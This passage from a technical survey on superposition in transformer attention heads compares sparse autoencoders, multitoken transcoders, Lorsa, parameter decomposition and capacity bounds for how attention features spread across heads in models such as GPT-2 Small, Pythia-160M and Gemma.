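The paper's main example of a feature spread over heads comes from the second layer of GELU-2L. The feature is active within questions that begin with "Which", and it makes a question mark more likely. Over 10 million tokens, three heads each accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the feature's direct attribution. That threshold is low, since an equal split among the layer's eight heads would give each 12.5%. But the other five heads each accounted for less than 10%, so the three together must account for more than half.

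The heads' information came mostly from the word "Which", which accounted for more than half of the variance across all heads, and for over 95% when the feature's activation was above 2. But the three heads did not behave identically. In one text that contained "Which" twice, head 1.7 attended mainly to the more recent one, while head 1.3 attended about equally to both. Head 1.5 was important to the feature by direct attribution but not by decoder weights, and the researchers could not fully explain this difference.

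Kissane and colleagues saw the feature as a sign that SAEs could help researchers study attention head superposition, but did not claim it was a confirmed case. The three heads might jointly implement one attention feature, or the SAE might have combined slightly different features from different heads.

SAE training favours combining the outputs of heads that write together into a single feature, even if the heads do different things and have dimensions to spare. Suppose one head writes the unit vector u₁ with strength 3 in every "Which" question, and another writes u₂ with strength 4. The two vectors are at right angles because the heads have separate coordinates in z_cat. With one dictionary feature for each head, the activations are 3 and 4, so the L1 penalty is proportional to 7. A single feature with the direction (3u₁ + 4u₂)/5 reconstructs the same output with an activation of 5, which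 reduces both the penalty and the number of active features.

A direction that spans several heads shows that the layer's output is distributed across heads. Superposition would also require the layer to represent more features than it has dimensions. The size of the dictionary cannot show this because the researchers chose it. For GPT-2 Small, they used 24,576 dictionary features for the 768 dimensions of z_cat, a ratio of 32.

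The 450 induction features come closer to showing superposition. Each has at least 60% of its weight in head 1.6, which has 64 dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. If "this token is next" counts as a separate feature for each token, these features overlap much as features do in the neuron theory. But this superposition would be within one head's output, and it could occur even in a layer that has a head for every attention feature.

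### Why a head attends

Direct feature attribution treats the attention weights as fixed, so it shows which tokens contributed to an activation but not why the heads attended to them. It can therefore miss a token that affects a feature only through attention. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the one token that activates a feature. If another token with the same attention score appears, the first token's share drops to 44%. If the second token contributes nothing to the feature directly, its attribution is zero, even though it removed nearly half of the activation.

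Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, found effects of this kind in GPT-2 Small. They trained a separate SAE on each head and used the weights to derive rules for when each feature is active. One feature is active on "com" when "://" came earlier, which suggests the end of a web address. If "twitter" is also in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Someone who looked only at the examples that activate the feature most strongly would see ordinary web addresses and miss the effect of "twitter".

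Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect for features in the first layer by adding one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text. Average activation fell as they added more copies. Their figures for the share of features with a possible distractor range from over a quarter to a majority. They also found a few features that depend on counts, including one that tends to be more active when "games" has appeared several times.

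Rules that ignore such effects still work fairly well. A list of about 100 skip-trigram-like patterns was enough to predict when most features were active, though the predictions were worse in later layers. With one SAE per head, no feature can span several heads, so the study provides little evidence about attention head superposition. Friedman and colleagues leave the question of how features from single heads combine to future work.

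### Attribution graphs and newer dictionaries

Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried using attention output SAEs in attribution graphs, which show how features contribute to one another and to a particular prediction. The graphs were based on a sparse model that replaces the MLP layers. Each connection in such a graph sums all the paths through attention heads in every layer. The SAEs let the researchers locate a step at a particular layer and position and see which feature was involved.

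They found this moderately useful, but less so than they had expected. The features were broadly interpretable and included the induction and succession features that Kissane and colleagues had described. However, the features often resembled ones already in the graph, or were easy to guess from them.

Jermyn and colleagues generally preferred multitoken transcoders, which give each feature a fixed combination of heads and show both the token that information comes from and the one it goes to. An attention output SAE shows only where the information arrives, and each head's contribution to a feature varies from prompt to prompt, as in the example with two texts. This kind of SAE also doesn't help explain how attention patterns form. Its main advantage is easier training, because it can process one token position at a time.

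The SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained are now old, and most of their work was on a model with about 100 million parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) provided open SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, including SAEs on attention outputs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended this to every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its attention SAEs also read the outputs of all heads before the output matrix, so they can be divided into heads in the same way. Each layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features, with a target L0 of 10 or 100.

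McDougall and colleagues report that replacing attention outputs with SAE reconstructions consistently increases the model's loss less than doing the same for the residual stream. An attention layer's output is only one of many vectors added to the stream, so this does not mean that the attention SAEs are better. The share of variance left unexplained is about the same for both. To measure interpretability, they had a language model write an explanation of each feature and then try to use it to predict which texts would activate the feature. The published scores are for SAEs on the residual stream, so they cannot be compared with the 80% average that Kissane and colleagues found for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team has since made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

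## Sparse substitutes for attention layers and their weights

A sparse autoencoder describes an attention layer's output at one position, but not the attention pattern that brought the information there. Researchers have looked for attention features more directly by training sparse substitutes for whole attention layers and by splitting a layer's weights into small pieces.

### A wide replacement layer

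Jermyn and colleagues took an attention layer from a language model and trained a replacement with many more heads to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. They hoped that each head in the replacement would be one attention feature. The idea resembles the gated attention blocks that Mathwin and colleagues tried on toy models.

A wide layer could simply copy the original heads and leave the rest unused. To prevent this, Jermyn and colleagues added a penalty that makes complicated heads expensive:

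Σ_h (‖W_QK,h‖_* ‖W_OV,h‖_*)^β, with β between 1/2 and 1

Here ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. If a matrix has rank r and all its nonzero singular values are 1, its nuclear norm is r. The norm is therefore a smooth substitute for the rank, which training cannot adjust gradually.

An example with β = 0.75 shows why β has to be above 1/2. Suppose one head implements four independent skip-trigrams, so that both of its matrices have rank 4. Its penalty is (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8. Four heads with one rule each have a total penalty of only 4, so splitting the rules up lowers the penalty. In general, the penalty is N^(2β) for one head with N rules and N for N heads with one rule each, so splitting lowers the penalty when β is above 1/2.

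Suppose an induction head compares tokens along 16 dimensions and copies 4 dimensions of information. Its penalty is (16 × 4)^0.75, or about 22.6. Four heads could copy one dimension each, but each would have to repeat the whole comparison, for a total penalty of 4 × 16^0.75 = 32. The penalty is therefore lower when induction stays in one head, and this holds for any β below 1. In practice, Jermyn and colleagues could avoid computing the nuclear norm, which is slow, because penalising the squared entries of W_Q and W_K leads to the same minima.

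The trained layers contained some heads for specific skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The researchers' best guess is that they had not optimised the training well. Layers with many heads were hard to run efficiently, there were many possible loss functions and settings, and they had no clear score for comparing versions. They still think the approach could probably work, but they moved on to experiments on smaller questions.

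### Multitoken transcoders

One of these experiments keeps the original heads' attention patterns and learns everything else. A multitoken transcoder reads the residual stream at every position of a text and predicts what the attention layer writes. It has three parts:

1. An encoder like that of an SAE gives each feature i an activation f_i(s) at each source token s.
2. A head loading vector c_i says how much feature i draws on each head. It mixes the original patterns into one pattern for the feature, Σ_h c_i,h A_h.
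3. The transcoder moves the activations along this pattern and multiplies the result by the feature's decoder direction d_i.

Its output at position t is therefore

ŷ_t = Σ_i [Σ_s (Σ_h c_i,h A_h(t, s)) f_i(s)] d_i

The mix can also include an identity pattern, in which each token attends only to itself. This lets the transcoder also imitate an MLP layer, if the researchers train it to predict the residual stream after the whole layer. The training loss combines the squared error, an L1 penalty on the activations, and a small penalty on negative values before the ReLU. This last penalty keeps features from becoming permanently inactive.

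Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. Many features had clean attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s or the first break in a repetitive piece of code. Another tracked negative sentiment that the text was about to negate, writing positive values before the reversal and negative values after it. Induction features drew mainly on heads already known to perform induction, and many of these features had almost identical loading vectors.

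Some features attended positively to the present token and negatively to the one before. Suppose such a feature has an activation of 1 on every token of a quotation and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting the previous token's value from the present token's gives 1 on the first token of the quotation, 0 on the rest and −1 on the token just after it. Jermyn and colleagues don't know what the model uses these features for, but suggest they may detect edges in this way.

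### One head per feature

To test for attention head superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second kind of transcoder in which each feature could use only the head with the largest loading. These single-head transcoders usually needed two to four times the L0 to reach the same error. Their features also looked worse, attending much more often between tokens that seemed unrelated or didn't fit the pattern of the feature's other examples. The researchers said the result made them moderately more confident that attention superposition occurs.

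This result is good evidence that attention features often don't line up with single heads. It is weaker evidence of superposition, because the ordinary transcoder can represent anything the single-head version can, and more. With good training, it should therefore never do worse, whatever the layer is like.

The same result can occur even when a layer has as many heads as attention features. Take a layer with two of each, and suppose again that Head 1 attends to the relevant token for both P and Q, while Head 2 does so only for P. The pattern for Q is then A_1 − A_2. An ordinary transcoder can give feature Q the loadings (1, −1) and get a clean pattern. A single-head transcoder has to move Q's information along the whole pattern of Head 1, which includes attention for P, and then cancel the unwanted part with a second feature that uses Head 2. Two features are then active instead of one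 wherever a token contains something for Q to move, so the L0 doubles and one of the features looks confusing.

Multitoken transcoders also mix patterns in the same way as Anthropic's toy model of five attention features in two heads. Jermyn and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it makes the transcoder's performance an indirect test of the toy model. But a linear mix of patterns is useful whenever heads share work, which can happen even when there are enough heads. A useful control would be to train both kinds of transcoder on a layer known to have fewer attention features than heads. This would show how large a performance gap between them to expect without superposition.

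### Where and what

Jermyn and colleagues also asked whether where a layer attends is related to what it moves. If the two were independent, a list of ordinary residual-stream features and a separate list of attention patterns could describe the layer. Multitoken transcoders would then have little advantage over SAE features moved through the heads.

In a first comparison, the researchers moved each SAE feature through whichever head carried most of it in a given text. Each feature could use only one head per text, but that head could vary between texts, which a transcoder does not allow. The transcoder features looked slightly cleaner.

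A second comparison used an encoder trained purely for an SAE and a separate decoder trained afterward to move the encoder's features through single heads. The resulting features were much harder to interpret than those of an ordinary single-head transcoder, and many attended broadly or to unrelated things. The combined model did slightly better when very few features were active and the error was high, but otherwise it was about as good or substantially worse.

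The researchers concluded that "where" and "what" are probably coupled. The second comparison has the same weakness as the single-head test, since we would expect an encoder trained for attention to do better at it than one trained for something else. Still, the loss of readability suggests that SAE features are often the wrong units for describing what heads move.

The loading vectors offered a way to look for distinct kinds of attention feature. A skip-trigram needs to move only one dimension of information, while induction has to copy many. Each transcoder feature writes in only one direction, so a broad copying operation should appear as a large cluster of features with nearly the same loadings. If attention features came in these two kinds, there would be many small clusters and a few large ones.

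Jermyn and colleagues grouped the vectors with k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters. The cluster sizes followed a smooth power law over many orders of magnitude in the number of clusters. An autoencoder trained on value vectors from two layers gave a similar distribution. These results suggest a continuum from features that move a single dimension to features that copy large parts of the residual stream.

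However, the number of features in a cluster is an imperfect measure of its dimension. In Kissane and colleagues' SAEs, at least 450 induction features depended mainly on one head with 64 dimensions. The power law also leaves no natural number of clusters to compare with the number of heads. That comparison would be closer to the definition of attention head superposition than comparing heads with transcoder features, because the researchers chose the number of transcoder features.

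### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

Multitoken transcoders take the attention patterns as given. He and colleagues, at Fudan University, returned to the idea of a wide replacement layer that learns its own patterns, but left fewer choices open. Each unit of their Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, is an attention head that reads a single number from each token and writes along a single direction. For unit u,

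A_u = softmax(X W_Q,u (X W_K,u)ᵀ)

z_u = A_u X v_u

where v_u is a vector, so X v_u contains one number per token. At each position, only the K units with the largest values of z_u write anything, and the output is the sum of z_u o_u over those units, with o_u the direction in which unit u writes. Because K fixes the sparsity in advance, training only has to minimise the squared error, with no penalty to tune.

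| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active units per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate attention patterns | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters, original and Lorsa | 2.25M and 18M | 64M and 512M |

He et al. trained Lorsa on every layer of both models, using 800 million tokens for each. Each layer has far fewer separate attention patterns than units because units share query and key weights, in groups of 64 in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. Lorsa needs this sharing because it works badly with low-rank query and key weights, and full-sized ones for every unit would take too many resources. Its performance also dropped sharply when a layer had fewer separate patterns than the original layer had heads.

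He and colleagues acknowledge that a group of units with a shared pattern is almost an ordinary head with a sparsity limit on its output. Some groups contain units with related but distinct functions, while others have no obvious theme. An attention feature is defined as one pattern and one linear map, so if each group counts as one feature, a Lorsa layer for Pythia-160M has at most 96 attention features rather than 6,000.

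In a test similar to Anthropic's single-head comparison, He and colleagues fixed Lorsa's query and key weights to those of the original heads, so that every unit had to use one original head's pattern. This left 12.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.3% when units learned these weights from a random start and 11.2% when they started from the original weights but could change them. He and colleagues take this to mean that Lorsa learns something about attention that the original weights don't contain.

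The difference is small, however, and supports superposition less strongly than the single-head transcoders did. The two experiments are hard to compare directly because Lorsa fixes the number of active units and measures error, whereas Anthropic compared the number of active features at equal error. A small difference in error could correspond to a large difference in the number of active features. Lorsa also cannot subtract one head's pattern from another's, so its learned patterns may miss some of what a linear mix can capture.

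### What the units do

Some units in Pythia-160M are finer-grained versions of known heads. Some perform induction for one token, such as "ve", or for last names. Others find the next number in a sequence, suppress a word that has already appeared, link abbreviations to the words in front of them, or connect years of birth and death. Some attend only to the start of the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues also found units that attend from all the later tokens of a passage to words about one subject, such as the presidency or alcohol addiction. They suggest that these units keep the topic available for later predictions.

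The clearest example of units working together is arithmetic. When the prompt is "36+62=", three units retrieve information about the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and a third for numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Another three units identify 62. One is active for numbers that end in 2, one for numbers from 55 to 99, and one for numbers from 38 to 63.

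Some arithmetic units activate under several conditions. One unit is active in addition when the second number ends in 2, in multiplication when it is 2 or 12, and in division when it is 2. Another plays no role in addition or subtraction but is active in multiplication when the second number is 3, 6, 30 or 60. He et al. describe such conditions as unrelated rules of thumb. If they are right, Lorsa's units can still be polysemantic, and counting units does not give the number of attention features.

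In a comparison of Lorsa with SAEs of the same size, GPT-4o explained 100 Lorsa units and 100 SAE features in each layer of Pythia-160M. It wrote each explanation from eight strong examples, then used it to predict activity in four other strong examples and four random ones. A second version of the test used the contributions of earlier tokens instead of activations. Lorsa scored significantly higher in six of the 24 comparisons and SAEs in three. The other 15 showed no significant difference, so the scores give no strong reason to prefer either method.

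SAEs reconstructed the attention output more accurately than Lorsa, unsurprisingly, since they receive that output as input while Lorsa has to compute it from the residual stream. The two methods tended to make errors on the same tokens and in similar directions. Both also left most of their features or units inactive, even though the researchers tried to find better settings.

The ICLR 2026 version of He and colleagues' paper adds subtoken induction heads, which work on characters rather than whole tokens. It also describes an early attempt to replace every part of a toy transformer with sparse components, which revealed clean circuits.

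Lorsa's main advantage over SAEs is that each unit has a single attention pattern, computed from one set of query and key weights. An SAE feature may depend on several heads that attend for different reasons. OpenMOSS, the Fudan team behind Lorsa, has combined it with transcoders for MLP layers to trace computations through a whole model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a public tool that does this for Alibaba's open language model Qwen3-1.7B. For each Lorsa unit in a graph, the tool lists the features that contributed most to the attention, and also the pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens, that contributed most. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* dates the release of the underlying units to April 2026.

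These explanations describe the substitute and may not carry over to the original heads. Lorsa was trained only to match the layer's total output, so one of its units may attend to a token for a different reason than the original heads did.

### How many heads a unit uses

He and colleagues say in their main text that about 25% of Lorsa's units draw on several original heads, but the breakdown in their appendix puts the share at about half. In Pythia-160M, about half of the units depend mainly on one head, a quarter draw on two, an eighth on three, and an eighth on more than three. The 25% could refer only to the units that draw on two heads, or only to those that draw on three or more.

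To get these numbers, the researchers wrote each original head's output as a combination of the Lorsa units' outputs. The coefficients, averaged over more than a million tokens, give the head's contribution to each unit. For each unit, the researchers found the smallest number of heads that together contribute more than 90%.

The result depends on the 90% threshold. If one head contributes 85% of a unit and five others contribute 3% each, the unit counts as drawing on three heads, because the largest two contributions add up to 88% and the largest three to 91%. A unit with two heads at 50% each counts as drawing on only two, even though it depends less on any single head. Reporting the largest head's share as well would make the figures easier to interpret.

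As with SAEs, training also favors combining heads that usually write together, because a single unit for their sum uses only one of the 64 places at each token. Lorsa can therefore learn units that draw on several heads even when a layer has enough heads for all its attention features.

### Splitting the weights

Transcoders and Lorsa both replace the layer with something that produces similar outputs. Another approach divides up the original weights, so that every piece is part of the model itself. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, did this for a whole language model except its embeddings. The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six 128-dimensional attention heads.

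The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder Δ:

W = Σ_c w_c r_cᵀ + Δ

Subcomponent c reads how far the input points along r_c and writes that amount along w_c, so it has rank 1. The method can use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can represent computations in superposition.

Many sums of this kind give the same matrix. To choose between them, a second network assigns every subcomponent a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 0 means removing the subcomponent should make no difference there, and a value of 1 means it must be kept. Training then multiplies every subcomponent by a number m_c anywhere between g_c and 1, and requires the model's predictions to stay nearly the same. Other penalties keep the importances low, especially for subcomponents that are important at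 many tokens, and keep Δ small.

Bushnaq and colleagues choose some of the numbers m_c at random and others adversarially, by searching for the combination that damages the predictions most. The adversarial choice matters when two parts cancel. In the two-head algorithm for skip-trigrams, for example, Head 0 makes a prediction and Head 1 removes it if [0] is absent. In that case, removing both heads leaves the output unchanged, so a less strict test could classify both as unimportant. But removing only one changes the output, so a method that tests every combination has to classify both as important.

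The effect is large. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search without adversarial removal found six subcomponents that on their own gave "her" a probability of 0.895. But when Bushnaq and colleagues adversarially switched some of the others back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included adversarial removal kept 150 subcomponents.

The full decomposition has about 10,000 subcomponents that are ever important, of which an average of 205 are needed per token. It is only approximately faithful to the original model, whose prediction loss is 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all subcomponents switched on, but rises to 2.99 when each one is scaled by its causal importance. The original model reached that loss after about 9% of its training compute. The decomposition withstands about 20 steps of adversarial search reasonably well, but breaks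 down completely at 160.

### Three behaviours in attention layer 1

A query or key subcomponent can belong to several heads, because a layer usually stores the query weights of all its heads in one matrix and their key weights in another. Each subcomponent reads one direction of the residual stream, and w_c has a slice for every head. The attention score of head h between tokens i and j is then

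Σ_c Σ_c′ (r_c · x_i) (w_c,h · R w_c′,h) (r_c′ · x_j)

where c runs over the query subcomponents and c′ over the key subcomponents, and the matrix R depends on the distance between the tokens. Only the middle factor differs between heads. One can therefore take a single pair of subcomponents and see how much it adds to the attention scores of all six heads.

In layer 1, the second of the four layers, Bushnaq and colleagues studied three behaviours.

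The first is attention to the previous token. It is strongest in Head 1, which gives that token about 60% of its attention. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are responsible for much of this, and both are important on nearly every token. Together they raise the scores of nearby tokens in most of the layer's heads. Deleting the query subcomponent strongly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while deleting other query subcomponents had almost no effect.

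However, the heads do not seem to move the same information. The directions they read from the previous token overlap about as much as random directions would, or slightly less. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the layer may use several heads to carry more information than one head could. The heads would then be sharing one task that is too big for a single head, rather than performing more tasks than there are heads.

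The second behaviour is attention to boundaries in the text, such as punctuation, line breaks and brackets. It uses the same query subcomponent as the first, but a different key subcomponent, which is important on 16% of tokens. Head 4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, and Heads 0 and 5 attend to closer ones. When the current token is itself a boundary, Head 1 mostly attends to that token. This may be one behaviour spread over the layer, or several related behaviours, with different heads responsible for different ranges.

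The third links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it" or "there", as in "it seems" and "there is". One query subcomponent responds to the verbs and interacts with two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and one that responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The interaction is strongest in Head 3, weaker in Head 5, and almost absent in the other heads. The detector sometimes mistakenly attends from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

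The third behaviour gives some support to the idea that where a layer attends is linked to what information it moves. Four value subcomponents are often important along with either of the key subcomponents, but another is important only with the one for "there". By contrast, when the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", a value subcomponent in layer 3 carries information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost" along a general-purpose attention pattern, whose query and key subcomponents are active almost everywhere.

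The causal test on the previous-token behaviour is stronger evidence of distributed computation than comparing how well two substitutes fit, but its result depends partly on how the method defines subcomponents. Every query subcomponent reads the same direction for all six heads. If several heads each have a constant preference for recent tokens, a single subcomponent can represent all these preferences, and the penalty on causal importance encourages this. Deleting that subcomponent changes all those heads at once, even if each head uses its preference for a separate job.

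### Counting subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues use "attention head superposition" only for layers that implement more computations than the heads they spread them over, so three behaviours in six heads do not qualify. They say this kind of superposition might not happen in general.

Their decomposition is nevertheless useful for counting, because the number of active subcomponents depends less on the researchers' choices than the number of active transcoder features does. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight, between 6,500 and 7,000 became active, by a slightly stricter definition of active. The number of active transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

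Layer 1 uses 15 query subcomponents, 48 key subcomponents, 226 value subcomponents and 97 output subcomponents. Each of the four matrices is 768 by 768 and has fewer subcomponents than dimensions, so by this measure the layer has enough dimensions. Even a single head, with 128 dimensions for comparing tokens, could fit all 15 query directions or all 48 key directions without overlap.

The layer could still have too few heads. Its 15 query and 48 key subcomponents form 720 possible pairs, which all act through six attention patterns. Most of these pairs may do nothing useful, and several may belong to one attention feature, so 720 is only an upper limit on what there is to explain. A head could also combine many pairs without interference if they rarely apply together.

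The count may also be too low. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether their input was strongly positive or strongly negative. The reconstruction is also approximate, so the method may have missed rarer computations. Layer 1 is a poor place to look for overload because it has only 848 active subcomponents, including those in its MLP. Layers 0 and 3 have roughly 3,500 each, so their attention would be a more demanding test.

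### Half the units, or nearly all

The methods give different estimates of how often a piece of attention draws on several heads. He et al. put the share at a quarter in their main text and about half in their appendix. Bushnaq et al. write that attention subcomponents usually span several heads, and they found no query or key subcomponent in layer 1 that belonged to only one head. Much of the difference arises because the methods count different things.

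| Method | What the researchers count | When it involves several heads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitoken transcoder | A feature with a mix of the original patterns | Restricting it to one head makes the fit worse | Usually 2 to 4 times the L0 at equal error |
| Lorsa | A unit with its own output direction and a shared pattern | No single head contributes more than 90% of its output | About half of the units in Pythia-160M |
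| Parameter decomposition | A rank-1 piece of one weight matrix | It has nonzero weights in more than one head | All query and key subcomponents in layer 1 |

The number of heads a subcomponent spans can depend greatly on the criterion. The query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" has some weight in every head, so it spans the whole layer by the last criterion in the table. But its weight is concentrated in Head 3 and, to a lesser extent, Head 5, so a 90% threshold might assign it to two heads, or perhaps just one. Bushnaq and colleagues regard nonzero weights as only weak evidence of a distributed computation, so they also studied attention scores and deletions.

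The methods also divide attention into pieces of different sizes. A Lorsa unit includes both the choice of where to attend and the information that moves, while a subcomponent belongs to only one of the four weight matrices. Several heads can read the same query direction and still attend to different tokens because they combine it with different keys, so they would share a subcomponent but not an attention feature. Finally, Pythia-160M has twelve heads of 64 dimensions in each layer, whereas the Goodfire model has six heads of 128, so computation may be spread across heads differently in the two models. Running the methods on the same layer and measuring each head's share of the effect on the output in the same way would distinguish between these explanations.

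## Superposition in the choice of where to attend

Multitoken transcoders take attention patterns as given and Lorsa learns its own, so neither explains why the original head attended to one token rather than another. That depends on the QK circuit, where the theory of neurons is hardest to apply. Features contribute separately to a neuron's input, but they affect an attention score in pairs because the score is a product of two vectors. The softmax then makes the attention each token receives depend on the scores of all the others.

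### Scores as sums of feature pairs

Suppose the residual stream at position i is a sum of features, x_i = Σ_a f_a(i) d_a, where f_a(i) is the strength of feature a and d_a is its direction. The score that position i gives to position j is then

x_i W_QK x_jᵀ = Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) T_ab, with T_ab = d_a W_QK d_bᵀ

Here a is a feature of the current token (the query side) and b is a feature of the earlier token (the key side). With n features, the table T has n² entries, but its rank is at most d_head. If 50 features are active at each position, the score is a sum of 2,500 terms, whereas reading one feature from one vector takes a sum of only 50.

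The pentagon from the 2022 toy model shows what can go wrong. Let feature 1 mean that a token is a first name and feature 2 that it is a surname. A head with a d_head of 1 should attend from first names to surnames, so it multiplies the readout of feature 1 at the current token by the readout of feature 2 at the earlier one. This gives the following table T:

| Query feature | Key feature 1 | Key feature 2 | Key feature 3 | Key feature 4 | Key feature 5 |
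|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.25 | −0.81 | −0.25 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.81 | −0.25 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

We want only the entry of 1. The largest errors in magnitude are the four entries of −0.81, which can hide a real match. The largest positive errors are the four entries of 0.65, which come from multiplying two negative overlaps and can produce a false match. In the neuron model, a ReLU makes negative overlaps harmless, but the attention score has no ReLU.

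Competition between tokens for attention can make the errors worse. Suppose the current token is a first name and has no other features. Token A is a surname that also has feature 4, so its score is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Token B is not a surname but has features 1 and 3, so its score is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. If the head multiplies its scores by 10 to sharpen its attention, B gets about 70 times as much attention as A.

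The softmax also removes interference that affects all tokens equally, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the attention pattern unchanged. An attention sink can filter out weak matches, much as a negative bias does for a neuron. With the scores multiplied by 10 and a sink that always scores 8, a wanted pair gets 88% of the attention when there are no other matches, while a false match with a score of 6.5 gets 19%. But four such false matches together get 48%, so errors add up over the length of the text, which doesn't happen in the neuron model.

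### One pair per parameter

In *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024) ask how many feature pairs one head can check for. They fix a list of pairs, each with one query-side feature and one key-side feature, and require the head's attention score to equal the number of listed pairs that are present, to within a small error.

To check for one pair (a, b), the QK matrix can be the outer product d_aᵀ d_b, which has rank 1. Adding the outer products for several pairs usually raises the rank by one each time, so a head with 64 dimensions has room for about 64 unrelated pairs. Vaintrob and colleagues fit in more by accepting some error:

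1. They add up the outer products for all the pairs on the list, however many there are.
2. They project one side of the sum onto d_head random directions, which reduces its rank to d_head.
3. They scale up the result by d_model/d_head, so that a matching pair still adds about 1 to the score.

Suppose each of two tokens has one active feature, and neither feature is on the list. Each listed pair then adds an error of about 1/√(d_model d_head), with a random sign. For P pairs, the errors add up to about √(P/(d_model d_head)). The total stays below the signal of 1 if P is less than d_model × d_head, ignoring logarithmic factors. The query and key weights have twice that many parameters, so the head can check for roughly one pair per parameter.

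The argument assumes that features are either on or off, that only a few are active at once, and that their directions are random. Each feature can be in at most about d_head of the pairs, because a pair causes a larger error when one of its two features is present. The argument is heuristic. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) later gave formal proofs for computing many logical ANDs with few neurons, but these proofs concern MLP layers.

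For a head in GPT-2 Small, d_model × d_head is 768 × 64, or about 49,000 pairs. The limit is far lower if the errors have to be small. With k features active at each token, the typical error is k times as large. Keeping the typical error at 0.2 then limits the head to about 2,000 pairs if each token has one active feature, and only about 80 if each has five. Vaintrob and colleagues also found high interference in rough calculations for networks a few hundred neurons wide. They expect real networks could learn similar but more efficient algorithms.

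A head can check for many more pairs if the pairs are related. If any feature in one group can go with any feature in another, the head can sum the feature vectors in each group, and a single outer product of the two sums checks for every combination. By the same kind of estimate, a head could check for up to d_model² pairs this way. The number can be even larger if one linear map turns each query feature into its partner. The simplest case is a head that looks for tokens similar to the current one, where each feature is its own partner. Such a head only needs to approximate the identity matrix, however many features there are.

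As with skip-trigrams, the length of the list therefore does not show how much capacity a head needs. Vaintrob and colleagues acknowledge that a list of pairs is not the simplest description of a head that looks for similar tokens. They suggest that a head could learn to match tokens in general by memorising pairs of the form "feature a here, feature a there". As it memorises more pairs, the sum of their outer products approaches the identity matrix, and the head begins to match features it never memorised.

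They also discuss whether their construction shows superposition at all. Any QK matrix of rank d_head is exactly a sum of d_head products, each of one query direction and one key direction. Described this way, the head computes only d_head things and has room for all of them, so there is no superposition. They answer that each of these directions would mix many features and have no short description. People trying to understand the head would want the list of feature pairs instead.

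### Capacity theorems

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) proves bounds for a closely related task. The task has m items, represented by vectors with d_model dimensions, and m′ relations, each pointing from one item to another. Given any selection of the items as context, an attention layer has to find which of the selected items are related. Adler measures the layer's size by its total key dimension, D_K, which is the number of heads multiplied by the key dimension of each head.

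The lower bound says that D_K must be at least of order

(m′/d_model) log(m²/m′)

This is roughly because specifying m′ relations among m² possible ones takes about m′ log(m²/m′) bits, and the key weights contain only d_model × D_K numbers in which to store those bits.

Adler also gives constructions that come close to this bound. The main ones assume that each item points to exactly one other item, that the items' vectors are random, and that d_model is at least a constant times log m.

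- In a simplified layer, a relation counts as present if its highest score in any head exceeds a threshold. With m/d_model heads of order log m dimensions each, the layer finds every relation correctly in every context, with a probability of at least 1 − 1/m³. D_K is then of order (m/d_model) log m.
- In a layer with an ordinary softmax, the heads need order (log m)² dimensions each. The heads' attention to the right item then adds up to more than 1/2, and to any other item to less than 1/2. This holds with the same probability for any fixed context, as long as the context is long enough compared with the number of heads. D_K is of order (m/d_model)(log m)².

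For the simplified layer, Adler extends the result to items with several targets. If no item has more than Δ relations, a D_K of order (m′/d_model + Δ) log m′ is enough. Apart from the logarithms and Δ, these results agree with Vaintrob and colleagues' estimate that the number of relations is limited by d_model × D_K, or about one per parameter.

Adler mainly wants to explain why many small heads work better than one large head, even when each item has only one target. In his constructions, a head first approximately removes the overlap between the items' vectors, leaving an error that grows with the number of items it serves. A head that serves B items needs order (B/d_model)² log m key dimensions. With 512 items and d_model = 64, eight heads that split the items evenly need about an eighth as many key dimensions in total as one head.

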